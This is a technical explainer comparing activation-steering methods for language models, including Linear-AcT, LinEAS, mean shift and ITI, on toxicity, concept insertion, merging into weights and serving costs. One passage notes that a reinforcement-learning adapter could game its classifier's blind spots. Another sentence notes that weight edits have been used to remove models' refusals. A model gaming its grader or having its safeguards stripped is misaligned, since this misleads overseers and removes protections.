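A change in one layer alters the activations in all later ones. Suppose a neuron in the second layer averages 2 on source sentences and 6 on target sentences, and inserting a map in the first layer raises the source average to 5. A mean shift computed from the original activations would still add 4, taking the source average to 9. A shift computed after inserting the first map would add only 1, taking the source average to 6.

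Linear-AcT fits its maps one layer at a time. It fits and inserts the first layer's maps, runs the examples through the model again to fit the second layer's, and continues to the last layer. Rodríguez and colleagues did the same for the mean shift in their tests. They report that this works better than fitting all layers at once, but the measured benefit is small. On Gemma-2-2B, toxicity after Linear-AcT was 0.56% with layer-by-layer fitting and 0.65% without it, and results varied by about 0.2 points between runs. On Llama-3-8B, the two procedures gave nearly the same results.

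Even this procedure accounts only for earlier layers, because each map brings its own layer's activations close to the target regardless of what later layers will do with them. Rodríguez and colleagues avoid this in LinEAS by training the layers' maps together.

### How much of the map to apply

Users may want only a little of the change. Linear-AcT mixes the original activation with the transported one:

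T(a, λ) = (1 − λ) · a + λ · (ωa + β)

At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the map applies in full. At λ = 0.5, the example's source values become 2.5, 4 and 5.5, so their average and spread are both halfway to the target's.

Rodríguez and colleagues present this bounded scale as an advantage over methods that compute a + λβ, where λ has no natural upper limit. For a mean shift, however, the two formulas are identical, since (1 − λ)a + λ(a + β) = a + λβ. The meaning of λ = 1 is therefore just as clear for a mean shift, because the averages coincide there. The criticism applies better to ITI with a classifier, because the classifier's weights give a direction but not a distance. In the toxicity tests, the best strength for ITI was 8 on Gemma-2-2B, 13 in another type of layer in Gemma, and 3 on Llama-3-8B.

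When the aim is to remove a behaviour, Linear-AcT changes only activations between the lowest and highest source values, because a few hundred sentences give little information about extreme values. In the example this range is 0 to 4, so the method leaves an activation of −6 unchanged instead of moving it to 2. The rule creates a jump at the edge of the range, because 4 becomes 7 while 4.1 stays at 4.1.

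In tests on Gemma-2-2B, removing the limit raised perplexity, and limiting the map to a narrower range left more toxicity. Limiting the map to the full observed range removed the most toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity by less than one point. To add a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues drop the limit and transport every activation.

### Less toxic text from Gemma and Llama

To compare the methods, Rodríguez and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead models to write toxic continuations. They used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. For each method, they report the type of layer and the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than one point.

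| | Gemma-2-2B: toxic outputs | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: toxic outputs | Llama-3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 53.1% | 5.80% | 65.3% |
| Turner and colleagues' vector | 3.96% | 53.0% | 5.57% | 65.5% |
| AurA | 2.12% | 53.0% | 1.90% | 65.5% |
| ITI with classifier | 0.74% | 52.6% | 1.60% | 64.7% |
| Mean shift | 0.54% | 51.6% | 1.38% | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 51.3% | 1.35% | 64.5% |

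On Llama, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of 4.3, compared with 7.5 on Gemma, but MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. The mean shift did about as well on both models, and its differences from Linear-AcT were much smaller than the variation between runs. For this task, fitting a scale as well as a shift did not measurably reduce toxicity further.

The size of the improvement depends on the judge. Rodríguez and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B-instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, to judge whether each continuation was toxic. With this judge, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity from 13.4% to 4.1% on Gemma, a factor of 3.2. On Llama, it reduced toxicity from 15.0% to 6.7%, a factor of 2.2, while the mean shift reduced it to 5.6%. Toxicity fell sharply under both judges, but the factor of 7.5 holds only for the classifier.

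Linear-AcT preserved variety slightly better than the mean shift and ITI. Self-BLEU measures how much generated texts overlap in wording, and lower scores mean more variety. The unsteered Gemma scored 0.130, Linear-AcT 0.134, the mean shift 0.140 and ITI 0.144.

ITI also looks better than its rank in the table suggests. Its best results came from changing the attention layers. On Gemma, this left 0.74% of outputs toxic with an MMLU of 52.6%, compared with 0.90% and 52.2% for Linear-AcT in the same layers, though Linear-AcT changed perplexity less. But ITI's results depended heavily on which layers it changed. In Gemma's feed-forward layers, it didn't reduce toxicity at all, while Linear-AcT reduced it to 1.30%.

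Linear-AcT also performs poorly in some layers. In Llama's feed-forward layers, it lowered the MMLU score by 3.4 points and left 2.23% of outputs toxic, while the mean shift lowered the score by 4.6 points. A developer applying either method to a new model would still need to compare layers, even if the strength can stay at 1.

### Making a model write about football

The fitted scale mattered more when the aim was to add a topic. Rodríguez and colleagues chose seven concepts: football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon. For each, they used 700 sentences containing the concept as the target set and 700 random sentences about other concepts as the source set. They then generated 500 sentences from Gemma-2-2B at each strength and asked Llama-3-8B-instruct whether the concept was present.

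With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1, in a median of 87% of the sentences. Above 1, the text quickly became less fluent and the concept appeared less often. The mean shift worked best at about 2.5, so a strength of 1 had not moved the activations far enough. ITI matched Linear-AcT at a strength of about 5, although its best strength for toxicity on the same model was 8. All three methods can introduce a concept, but only Linear-AcT worked best at the strength its theory predicts.

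Reducing toxicity may require a less precise intervention because there are many ways for a text not to be toxic. An activation that overshoots the target can still lead to harmless text. Precision matters more when the text has to be about a particular subject, such as clouds.

The samples also show that tone can change along with the topic. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the unsteered model wrote about an old man who lived in the forest and collected mushrooms. With the football map at a strength of 0.5, it wrote about a woman named Sarah who played soccer with her friends on Saturday mornings. At full strength, it dropped the fairy tale and wrote about watching football on TV and the history of the game in England. With the flower map, it similarly described sepals and petals. A map moves activations towards everything the target sentences have in common, and these sentences may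 have shared a factual tone as well as a subject.

### What separate straight lines cannot capture

Linear-AcT treats each neuron separately, so it cannot detect a difference that lies only in how neurons combine. For example, two neurons might always have equal values on source sentences, (0, 0) or (1, 1), and different values on target sentences, (0, 1) or (1, 0). The two values together distinguish the sets. But each neuron by itself takes the values 0 and 1 equally often in both sets, so the fitted map is T(a) = a, which changes nothing. The mean shift also changes nothing, because the averages are equal.

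A straight line also works poorly when a neuron's values form several clusters. Suppose the source values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the target values are 0, 0, 10 and 10, perhaps because the target set mixes two kinds of text. Least squares gives T(a) = 4a − 1, which produces −1, 3, 7 and 11. The two middle values fall in a gap where the target set has no values. Matching values by rank would give 0, 0, 10 and 10. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activations in current models have a single peak, which makes a line a reasonable choice. They leave curved maps and maps over several neurons to future work.

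No choice of map can make up for examples that miss part of the behaviour. *Whispering Experts* tested AurA on Falcon-7B-instruct with instructions designed to make the model toxic. AurA reduced toxicity in most cases, but it failed for a few instructions that told the model to be unethical and foolish. The researchers suspect that the Jigsaw comments, which are labelled for toxicity, don't necessarily capture those two traits.

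## Can an intervention trained on 32 examples match reinforcement learning?

In Apple's test, LinEAS, the successor to Linear-AcT, made one of four models, Gemma-2-2B, about as harmless as reinforcement learning did. It was trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. On the harder of two sets of prompts, reinforcement learning was clearly ahead on the other three models. Like Linear-AcT, LinEAS gives each neuron a straight-line map, T(a) = ωa + β, but it trains the maps of all layers together.

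### How a good fit in one layer can harm the next

Linear-AcT fits the first layer's maps, freezes them, and then fits the second layer's. Each map is the best straight line for its own layer, but a line rarely fits perfectly, and the next layer can magnify the remaining error.

Suppose a neuron takes the values 0, 2 and 4 on source sentences and 5, 5 and 8 on target sentences. Least squares gives T(a) = 0.75a + 4.5, which produces 4.5, 6 and 7.5, so no value is off by more than 1. Now suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs 0 for inputs up to 5 and ten times the excess for inputs above 5. It produces 0, 0 and 30 on the target sentences but 0, 10 and 25 on the steered source sentences, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 10. The second layer's own map can only scale and shift these values, so its best fit to the target outputs is about −4.7, 7.9 and 26.8.

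The map T(a) = 1.5a + 2 fits the first layer less well. It produces 2, 5 and 8, so it misses the lowest target value by 3. But the second neuron then produces exactly 0, 0 and 30 and needs no correction. Fitting the first layer alone by least squares would never produce this map.

Rodríguez and colleagues call the earlier, locally fitted methods "inherently crude" for this reason. They argue that maps fitted this way cause unintended shifts when the model processes text outside the examples.

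### One loss for all layers

LinEAS measures the remaining mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the same idea of lowest-cost transport as Linear-AcT and also pairs values by rank. With squared costs, the squared distance for one neuron is

W² = (1/n) Σ (b₍ᵢ₎ − T(a₍ᵢ₎))²

where b₍ᵢ₎ is the target value with rank i and T(a₍ᵢ₎) is the steered source value with the same rank. In the example, the first neuron's value of W² is 16.7 without steering and 0.5 with the least-squares map.

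The loss adds up these values over every neuron in every steered layer:

loss = Σ over layers Σ over neurons W²

Fitting the two neurons in the example one after the other gives 0.5 for the first and 31.6 for the second, or 32.1 in total. The map that fits the first layer less well gives 3 and 0, or 3 in total, so minimising the sum favours it.

The intervention treats each neuron separately because there is so little data. A layer of Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model in the test, has about 1,500 steered activations. Thirty-two sentences are far too few to estimate how that many activations vary together, but they are enough for a rough estimate of each neuron's average and spread.

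Linear-AcT misses differences that lie only in combinations of neurons, but joint training can in principle still pick up some of them. If a later neuron responds to whether the values of two earlier neurons agree, its activations will differ between the sets, and the loss will include that difference. Training could then reduce the difference by changing the maps in the earlier layer.

### A thousand passes through the model

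Training begins with the target sentences. The researcher runs them through the unmodified model and stores their activations, which stay valid throughout because target sentences never pass through the maps. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Run a batch of source sentences through the model with the current maps in place.
2. Sort each neuron's steered values and compare them with the sorted target values.
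3. Work backwards through the model to find how a small change in each ω and β would affect the total loss.
4. Adjust every ω and β slightly, leaving the model's weights frozen.

The third part connects the layers. A map in the first layer affects the activations in every later layer, so its gradient reflects the mismatch in all of them. In the example, the large error at the second neuron would push the first neuron's map away from its least-squares fit.

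The code that Rodríguez and colleagues released runs the toxicity experiment for 1,000 training steps, with 32 sentences per batch and a learning rate of 0.1. It inserts the maps at normalisation layers, which rescale the model's activations. The instructions recommend at least four sentences per batch. A batch of one would contain only one value for each neuron, which gives no information about the spread of values.

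On Qwen-7B, training for 100 steps reduced toxicity only mildly, while training for 10,000 steps gradually worsened perplexity and MMLU accuracy. The researchers attribute this damage to overfitting, which is plausible because, with only 32 sentences, the maps can eventually match features that have nothing to do with toxicity.

### A penalty for every changed neuron

Most neurons probably have little to do with toxicity, and any unnecessary change to them could harm the model's other abilities. LinEAS can therefore add a penalty to the loss:

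penalty = γ · [ c₁ Σ ( |ω − 1| + |β| ) + c₂ Σ over layers √d · ( ‖ω − 1‖ + ‖β‖ ) ]

A neuron with ω = 1 and β = 0 is unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty. The first sum runs over individual neurons. In the second, ‖ω − 1‖ and ‖β‖ are the lengths of the vectors of changes for a whole layer, and d is the number of neurons in that layer. The coefficient γ sets the weight of the whole penalty, and c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each part.

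After each ordinary training step, the optimiser applies the first part by moving every ω towards 1 and every β towards 0 by a small fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, an ω of 1.20 becomes 1.19, and an ω of 1.004 becomes exactly 1. A neuron stays in the intervention only if the loss keeps pushing its map away from "no change". The second part shrinks all the changes in a layer together and, if they are small overall, returns all the layer's maps to "no change" at once, so the method selects layers as well as neurons.

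### The toxicity test

Rodríguez and colleagues estimated the interventions from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They tested four models on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and on TET, a much harder set of prompts, and used a classifier to count toxic outputs.

The main baseline was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model and trained by reinforcement learning, with the evaluation classifier's score as the reward. Another baseline put the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each prompt. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs, averaged over four runs, with RTP first and TET second. The figures come from an early version of the paper.

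| | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.00 / 23.09 | 4.00 / 13.39 | 4.30 / 18.62 | 3.92 / 25.16 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 4.07 / 21.02 | 4.60 / 12.32 | 4.20 / 15.69 | 6.80 / 21.22 |
| ITI with classifier | 1.87 / 18.16 | 1.17 / 7.15 | 2.83 / 15.18 | 2.97 / 20.68 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50 / 13.88 | 1.60 / 7.76 | 2.23 / 11.08 | 2.25 / 16.04 |
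| LinEAS | 1.07 / 12.70 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.30 / 12.09 | 1.88 / 15.39 |
| Adapter trained by reinforcement learning | 1.07 / 7.94 | 0.83 / 3.47 | 1.97 / 5.07 | 1.30 / 6.59 |

On Gemma, LinEAS reduced toxicity on RTP from 4.00% to 0.73%, and the adapter reduced it to 0.83%. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, as is the adapter's lead on TET (3.47% against 4.02%). On Qwen-1.5B, the two methods tied on RTP.

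The adapter's advantage on TET is much larger for the other models. It reduced Qwen-7B's share of toxic outputs from 25.16% to 6.59%, a factor of 3.8, while LinEAS reduced it to 15.39%, a factor of 1.6. LinEAS also left far more toxic text than the adapter on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-1.5B. Most of this gap would not show on RTP, where only 3% to 4% of outputs were toxic to begin with and any reasonable method removes a good share of them.

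Neither method reduced utility much. LinEAS lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point on every model and raised perplexity by at most 0.67. The adapter scored slightly higher than LinEAS on MMLU for three of the models. On Qwen-1.5B, for example, accuracy was 60.95% without an intervention, 60.78% with the adapter and 59.97% with LinEAS. The exception was DeepSeek-7B, where LinEAS scored 48.13% and the adapter 47.76%.

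In their final abstract, Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as "competitive with oracle-dependent methods that have access to strong supervision". The oracle, or source of correct labels, is the classifier here. "Competitive" fits the results better than the early version's claim that the interventions are "often on par" with the adapter. This is true on RTP but for only one model on TET.

The instruction in the prompt raised toxicity on RTP for three of the four models. On Qwen-7B, toxicity rose from 3.92% to 6.80%. On TET, the instruction reduced toxicity slightly, but by much less than steering did. These results cover one short instruction, and a better prompt might have reduced toxicity more.

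### What joint training added

Comparing LinEAS with Linear-AcT shows the value of joint training more clearly, because both use the same kind of map and the same sentences. Gemma benefited most. Its toxicity on RTP was 0.73% with LinEAS and 1.60% with Linear-AcT, and on TET it was 4.02% and 7.76%. The two Qwen models improved less, and their improvement on TET was close to the variation between runs. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT did slightly better on both sets of prompts.

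Even the result on Gemma needs some caution. The researchers chose the best layers for each method separately, and the LinEAS intervention had about 240,000 parameters, twice as many as Linear-AcT, so some of the improvement may come from steering more activations. Linear-AcT also left only 0.56% of Gemma's outputs toxic in its original tests, so it can do better than 1.60% on this model.

LinEAS was much less sensitive to which layers it changed, which is a practical advantage because Linear-AcT and ITI both require a search for suitable layers.

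Two other steering methods failed in this test. One was Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition (CAA). Applied to all layers of DeepSeek-7B, it left only 0.07% of outputs toxic on RTP, but perplexity rose above 1,000, so the model was no longer producing usable text. Gemma's MMLU accuracy fell to 26.86%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Applied only to a middle layer, CAA did far less damage but left toxicity on RTP about the same or slightly higher. The collapse is consistent with shifts accumulating across many layers, though the test doesn't isolate the cause. CAA was also at a disadvantage because Panickssery and colleagues had designed it for matched texts.

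The other was ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which trains small edits to a model's activations. On three of the models, it reduced toxicity less than LinEAS. On DeepSeek-7B, it reduced toxicity about as much as LinEAS but raised perplexity from 8.49 to about 52 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 48.31% to 35.56%.

Joint training takes longer than fitting each layer with a formula. With 32 sentences, estimating each intervention took:

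| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| ITI with classifier | 4 seconds |
| Linear-AcT | 16 seconds |
| LinEAS, 1,000 steps | 564 seconds |
| Adapter trained by reinforcement learning | 5,940 seconds |

LinEAS thus took about nine and a half minutes, roughly a tenth of the adapter's time but 35 times as long as Linear-AcT. The extra time seems well worth it for Gemma, but on DeepSeek-7B LinEAS reduced toxicity no more than Linear-AcT did.

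Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 sentences and found that LinEAS was still reliable. They present this as evidence that the method is not limited to very small datasets.

### What the reinforcement learning baseline can and cannot show

The adapter had an advantage over LinEAS because its reward came from the same classifier that graded the final results. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns a high reward, so if the classifier misses some kind of insult, the adapter can learn to use it while its measured toxicity still falls. LinEAS was trained only on the example sentences, without the classifier's scores.

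This matters because toxicity results depend on the judge, as they did in the earlier tests of Linear-AcT. Testing the adapter with a second judge that wasn't used to train it would show how much of its lead on TET is real.

The small dataset put the adapter at a disadvantage, because it also had only 32 examples and reinforcement learning usually benefits from many more. The restriction makes sense when people have to label the data, but a developer with a classifier could score any number of new outputs with almost no extra work and would have little reason to stop at 32 prompts. The adapter's results therefore don't show how well reinforcement learning works under normal conditions, and the gap on TET might be wider with more data.

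We can also conclude little from this comparison about preference fine-tuning as developers usually practise it. The adapter learned from a numerical score for each output, not from preference pairs or a reward model trained on human choices, and the test did not include DPO or KTO. A classifier that directly measures the property of interest gives a much clearer signal than a record of which answer somebody preferred, so preference training on the same task could do worse than this adapter, though with thousands of pairs it could also do better.

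Toxicity is also a favourable task for steering, so the result may not carry over to qualities that are hard to convey in 32 examples, such as what makes a good summary.

### Changing one activation in a hundred

To see how many neurons the intervention needs to change, Rodríguez and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient γ from 0 to 0.1 on Qwen-7B, using 32 sentences and three random seeds. Without the penalty, LinEAS changed nearly all of the roughly 100,000 activations it could reach. With a suitable penalty, it changed about 1% of them and toxicity stayed about the same. Perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved, as expected if most of the original changes were unnecessary. Stronger penalties eventually left too few changes to reduce toxicity well.

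Changing about 1,000 activations is therefore enough to produce LinEAS's full effect on this model. This doesn't show that toxicity is located in those particular neurons, because neurons often carry overlapping information. The penalty selects one group of neurons that is sufficient, but other groups might be sufficient too.

The researchers trained interventions in Gemma-2-2B for five concepts: day, night, elephant, football and fishing. With a strong penalty on whole layers, the changes consistently fell in the same few layers, whatever the concept. Depending on the settings, these were either middle layers (14 to 16) or earlier ones (5, 8 and 9).

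Sparse interventions also reflected meaning to some extent. The researchers compared the similarity between interventions for pairs of words with human ratings of how related those words are, taken from the MEN dataset. The two correlated strongly when the interventions were sparse, which suggests that the penalty removes changes unrelated to the concept.

### Asking for two concepts at once

A developer might want to combine interventions, for example to make a story mention both an elephant and fishing. The simplest way is to train a separate map for each concept and apply one after the other. The result depends on the order. If one map is T₁(a) = 0.5a + 5 and the other is T₂(a) = 2a + 1, applying T₁ first gives a + 11, while applying T₂ first gives a + 5.5.

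A more serious problem is that each map is designed for ordinary activations. The first map moves them towards "elephant", so the second map receives values unlike those in its source set.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with the five concepts from the layer experiment. They used Gemma-2-27B to write 50 sentences for each concept and 50 about generic situations, which served as the shared source set. They applied the maps to Gemma-2-2B, generated 200 sentences after the opening "Once upon a time", and used Qwen-7B-Instruct to identify which concepts were present.

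| | One map: its concept appears | Two maps: either concept appears | Two maps: both appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| LinEAS | 0.73 without a penalty | about 0.52 | 0.19 with both parts of the penalty |
| Prompt naming both concepts | not reported | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Linear-AcT was better than LinEAS at adding a single concept, but its maps almost never worked in combination. A developer who tested them one at a time would not have discovered this. LinEAS produced both concepts together about 15 times as often as Linear-AcT.

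Sparse maps should interfere less with each other because they are less likely to change the same neurons. However, adding the sparsity penalty to LinEAS raised the share of sentences containing both concepts only from 16% to 19%, so most of the improvement over Linear-AcT came from training the layers together.

LinEAS only slightly outperformed prompting, which produced both concepts in 17% of sentences. Even with the best LinEAS setting, about four out of five sentences lacked at least one of the two concepts. The researchers call prompting a strong baseline because the prompt names the concepts directly, while LinEAS conveys them only through activations. Gemma-2-2B is a small model, and a larger one would probably follow such a simple instruction much more often.

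## What does an intervention cost to tune, store and run?

Estimating an intervention takes seconds or minutes, as the LinEAS tests showed. A developer also has to find a layer and a strength that work, store the result, and apply it to every token the model writes. This last step can sometimes add no extra computation.

### When an intervention is free to run

Recall that a layer can absorb a scale ω and a shift β that directly follow it. If W is the layer's weight matrix and c its bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds, then

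ω(Wx + c) + β = diag(ω)W · x + (ωc + β)

The matrix diag(ω) has the scales on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it multiplies each row of W by the corresponding neuron's scale. For example, if a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and the map is 0.5h + 5, the merged neuron computes x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 5.5. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the merged neuron gives 8, the same as applying the map to the original neuron's output.

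A developer can merge a partial intervention in the same way. At strength λ, Linear-AcT's map has a scale of 1 + λ(ω − 1) and a shift of λβ, so at half strength the map above becomes 0.75h + 2.5. Rodríguez and colleagues report that a merged map adds no overhead when the model runs. If users want to choose λ themselves, the map has to stay separate, and each steered neuron needs one extra multiplication and one extra addition per token.

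### What prevents merging

Many current models, including Llama and Gemma, leave out most of the bias terms that could store a constant offset. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) concludes that such an offset cannot be absorbed into the weights. A developer could add the missing bias vector, but the model would no longer match its standard architecture, and the serving software would have to support the change. The problem affects Linear-AcT's best setting for toxicity on Gemma, because the normalisation layers there have a learned scale but no bias.

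Interventions that only multiply, such as AurA and AUSteer, avoid the problem. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply AUSteer to at most 100 activations. They point out that each input to a layer multiplies one column of its weight matrix, so scaling the input has the same effect as scaling the column. A developer can also remove a direction d of length one from a layer's output by replacing W with W − ddᵀW, which researchers have used to stop models from refusing requests. However, multiplying can only weaken or strengthen something already present in the activations.

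When Linear-AcT is used to remove a behaviour, it applies its map only within the range of the source examples by default. A single scale and shift cannot reproduce the jump at the edge of that range, so the default for reducing toxicity cannot be merged into the model and adds computation at inference. A developer who wants to merge the map has to drop the limit, and doing so raised perplexity on Gemma.

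Conditional interventions usually can't be merged into the model's weights. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), for instance, computes the steering strength from each input, so its change to the activations is not a fixed scale and shift.

Some input-dependent steering can still merge. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, train a score that estimates how strongly an activation vector x expresses a concept, and then move x in the direction that raises the score fastest. If the score is quadratic, xᵀAx + w·x + b with a symmetric matrix A, the steered vector is

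x + α(2Ax + w) = (I + 2αA)x + αw

where α is the strength and I is the identity matrix. The direction of steering now depends on x, but the whole operation is still a fixed matrix and a fixed vector, which a layer with a bias can absorb. They prove that no smooth score more complicated than a quadratic has this property.

On TruthfulQA, this method gave Llama-2-7B a combined truthfulness and informativeness score of 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for the mean shift. The score fell to 13.5% when Zhu and Khalili used the same probe's average direction for every input, so adapting the direction to each input did help. However, this method also gave the model a higher loss on ordinary text than the mean shift did, at 2.41 compared with 2.17.

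The method is hard to apply to the residual stream, where each block adds its result F(x) to the existing vector x. Scaling the sum also scales x, which reaches the next block without passing through any weights, so the software must apply the map at every token. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a full matrix requires about 17 million multiplications at each steered location, while a separate scale for each neuron requires 4,096.

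### A merged intervention is a weight edit

Once a developer has merged an intervention, the model file looks like that of a fine-tuned model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both kinds of change in one formula:

h = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (c + m₂Δc)

Fine-tuning a layer can change both its weights W and its bias c. A LoRA adapter changes W through two narrow matrices, and a steering vector changes only c. In a layer with 2,304 inputs and outputs, full fine-tuning uses about 5.3 million numbers, the smallest possible adapter uses 4,608, and a steering vector uses 2,304. As *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) explains, the smallest adapter adds one fixed direction, like a steering vector, but the input determines how much of it is added.

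The side effects are also similar. Xu and colleagues trained all three kinds of change on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and varied their strength. In each case, a stronger change made the target concept more likely until the effect levelled off. The model's ability to answer coherently and relevantly was best near zero strength and declined on either side. The decline seems to depend more on how far the activations move than on whether the developer stores the change as a vector or as weights.

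Fine-tuning weights and steering activations still can't fully reproduce each other's effects. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning the feed-forward weights changes only F(x) in the sum x + F(x), whereas a map applied after the block changes both terms together. Training weights and activations jointly gave results up to 3.8% better than the best result from training either alone.

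A merged adapter and a merged intervention both run at the speed of the original model, so a developer choosing between fine-tuning and steering is choosing how to find the change and how many parameters to fit.

### How much slower is a steered model?

If the intervention stays separate, the serving software must interrupt the model's normal computation. Researchers usually do this with hooks, functions that run when a layer finishes and can alter its output.

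In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built steering into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They measured its speed with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one A6000 graphics card. The steering vectors contained only zeros, so they could not change the length of the answers. The table shows the loss in throughput (tokens per second) compared with vLLM without steering.

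| | One layer | All 28 layers | Three vectors in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, up to 128 tokens | 11% | 21% | 34% |
| One request at a time, up to 2,048 tokens | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Many requests together, up to 128 tokens | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| Many requests together, up to 2,048 tokens | 4% | 6% | 9% |

The introduction to *EasySteer* reports that the software keeps 81% to 91% of normal throughput even with several vectors. This is true for batches of requests, but throughput fell to 66% of normal for a single short request.

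Adding 1,500 numbers is trivial next to a layer's matrix multiplications, so the arithmetic can hardly explain these losses. In three of the four rows, steering one layer accounts for most of the slowdown, and steering the other 27 adds little. The interruption is probably the main cause, and it should matter less in larger models, where each layer takes longer to run.

Results from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, fit this explanation. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that a steering vector increased generation time from 7.52 to 7.53 seconds on DREAM, a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts activations into thousands of separate features and back, slowed generation by 5% to 51%, depending on the model.

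The choice of software affects speed far more than the choice of vector. With long batches and all layers steered, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng, two older research tools. Much of this gap presumably comes from vLLM, which EasySteer runs on, because the older tools use a slower library. Steering can also offset its overhead by shortening answers. EasySteer reports 40% fewer tokens and better accuracy in a test on reasoning models that think for too long.

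Fast serving software can make steering less reliable. The experiments in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) also used hooks on vLLM, which cut running times from several hours to tens of minutes. However, vLLM sometimes discarded its stored results for earlier tokens and recomputed them without the intervention, so part of the text could lose its steering without warning. Its optimisations also caused small numerical errors that built up over long answers.

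### Storage for one user and for a million

A service might want a separate intervention for each user, for example to match a preferred writing style. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations in its residual stream, so one steering vector stored at two bytes per number takes up 4.6 kilobytes. The adapter that Rodríguez and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning has about 0.8 million numbers and takes up 1.6 megabytes, roughly 350 times as much.

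| | Numbers | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector in one layer | 2,304 | 4.6 KB | 4.6 GB |
| ITI in 26 layers | 59,904 | 120 KB | 120 GB |
| LinEAS in 52 normalisation layers | 239,616 | 0.48 MB | 480 GB |
| LoRA adapter | 0.8 million | 1.6 MB | 1.6 TB |
| Full copy of the model | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | 5,200 TB |

The 350-fold saving applies to the weakest intervention, a single vector in Gemma's middle layer, which in the toxicity test did not reduce toxicity. LinEAS, which matched the adapter on this model, needs almost a third of the adapter's space. A Linear-AcT map for the same layers is as large as the LinEAS map, and storing the observed range for each neuron doubles its size to 0.96 megabytes.

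Sparse interventions could recover most of the storage saving. On Qwen-7B, LinEAS kept its effect when it changed only about 1,000 activations. Storing a scale, a shift and a four-byte position for each would take about 8 kilobytes.

Steering methods that train more parameters may save nothing over an adapter. Adila and colleagues came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, on average, by training only 0.04% as many parameters as the model has. For a model of Gemma's size, that would be about a million parameters, more than the toxicity adapter has.

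Even 1.6 terabytes is not much storage for a company with a million users. The difference in size matters more in the graphics card's memory, where the interventions for all active users must fit beside the model. A thousand adapters would take up 1.6 gigabytes there, while a thousand vectors would take up 4.6 megabytes.

Merging doesn't help a service like this because it alters the shared weights, so each user would need a separate copy of every altered layer. A developer can merge the intervention to avoid extra computation at run time, or keep it separate to store only a few kilobytes per user, but can't do both.

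### The search for a layer and a strength

Published estimation times usually leave out the search for good settings. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. Trying a vector in each of them at five strengths, with 200 outputs per combination, means generating and judging

26 × 5 × 200 = 26,000 outputs

Generating the texts, at 100 tokens each, would take about five minutes at EasySteer's speed for short batches, but over an hour with repeng. Judging them costs more. At about eight cents per text, human judges would cost over $2,000 for the generated texts and about $5 for sorting the 64 example sentences. An AI judge could rate the generated texts for about $26.

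Two hundred outputs are also too few to rank similar settings reliably. If one setting leaves 1% of outputs toxic and another 2%, they will produce two and four toxic outputs on average, and chance could easily reverse their order. The best score among 130 combinations will be partly due to luck, so the developer should test that combination again on new prompts.

Searching in two stages requires fewer outputs. Testing every layer at one strength and then five strengths in the best layer takes 6,200 outputs, but it can miss a layer that works well only at a different strength. Researchers can also avoid generating text by measuring how a vector changes the probability of a multiple-choice answer, as Zhu and Khalili did for sycophancy. This change may not carry over to longer answers.

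Trying new settings takes less compute with steering than with preference fine-tuning. Running the examples through the model once records the activations of every layer, so estimating 26 mean-shift vectors takes little more compute than estimating one, and changing the strength requires no new estimate. In preference fine-tuning, each new value of a setting such as β or the learning rate requires another training run.

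### How researchers chose their settings

ITI needs the most tuning of the methods compared so far. Its best strength for toxicity on Gemma was 8 in the Linear-AcT paper, but in the LinEAS paper Rodríguez and colleagues chose 0.5 for all four models, including Gemma, after a simple search. Implementation differences may explain part of this gap, but a developer can't copy a strength from one paper into another project.

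Linear-AcT comes closest to avoiding a search over strengths, since a strength of 1 worked best for truthfulness too. Rodríguez and colleagues still had to choose the layers, and the best choice depended on the task. On Gemma, the method worked best against toxicity in the normalisation layers after each attention and feed-forward step, but worked best for truthfulness in all normalisation layers. The difference between tasks was larger for ITI, which worked best for truthfulness in Gemma's feed-forward layers but did not reduce toxicity there.

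LinEAS makes the choice of layers less important but adds training settings, such as the number of steps. For images, the paper used 1,000 steps, but the instructions for the code that Rodríguez and colleagues released recommend 50 for most styles. A developer who copied the paper's settings would therefore wait much longer than necessary.

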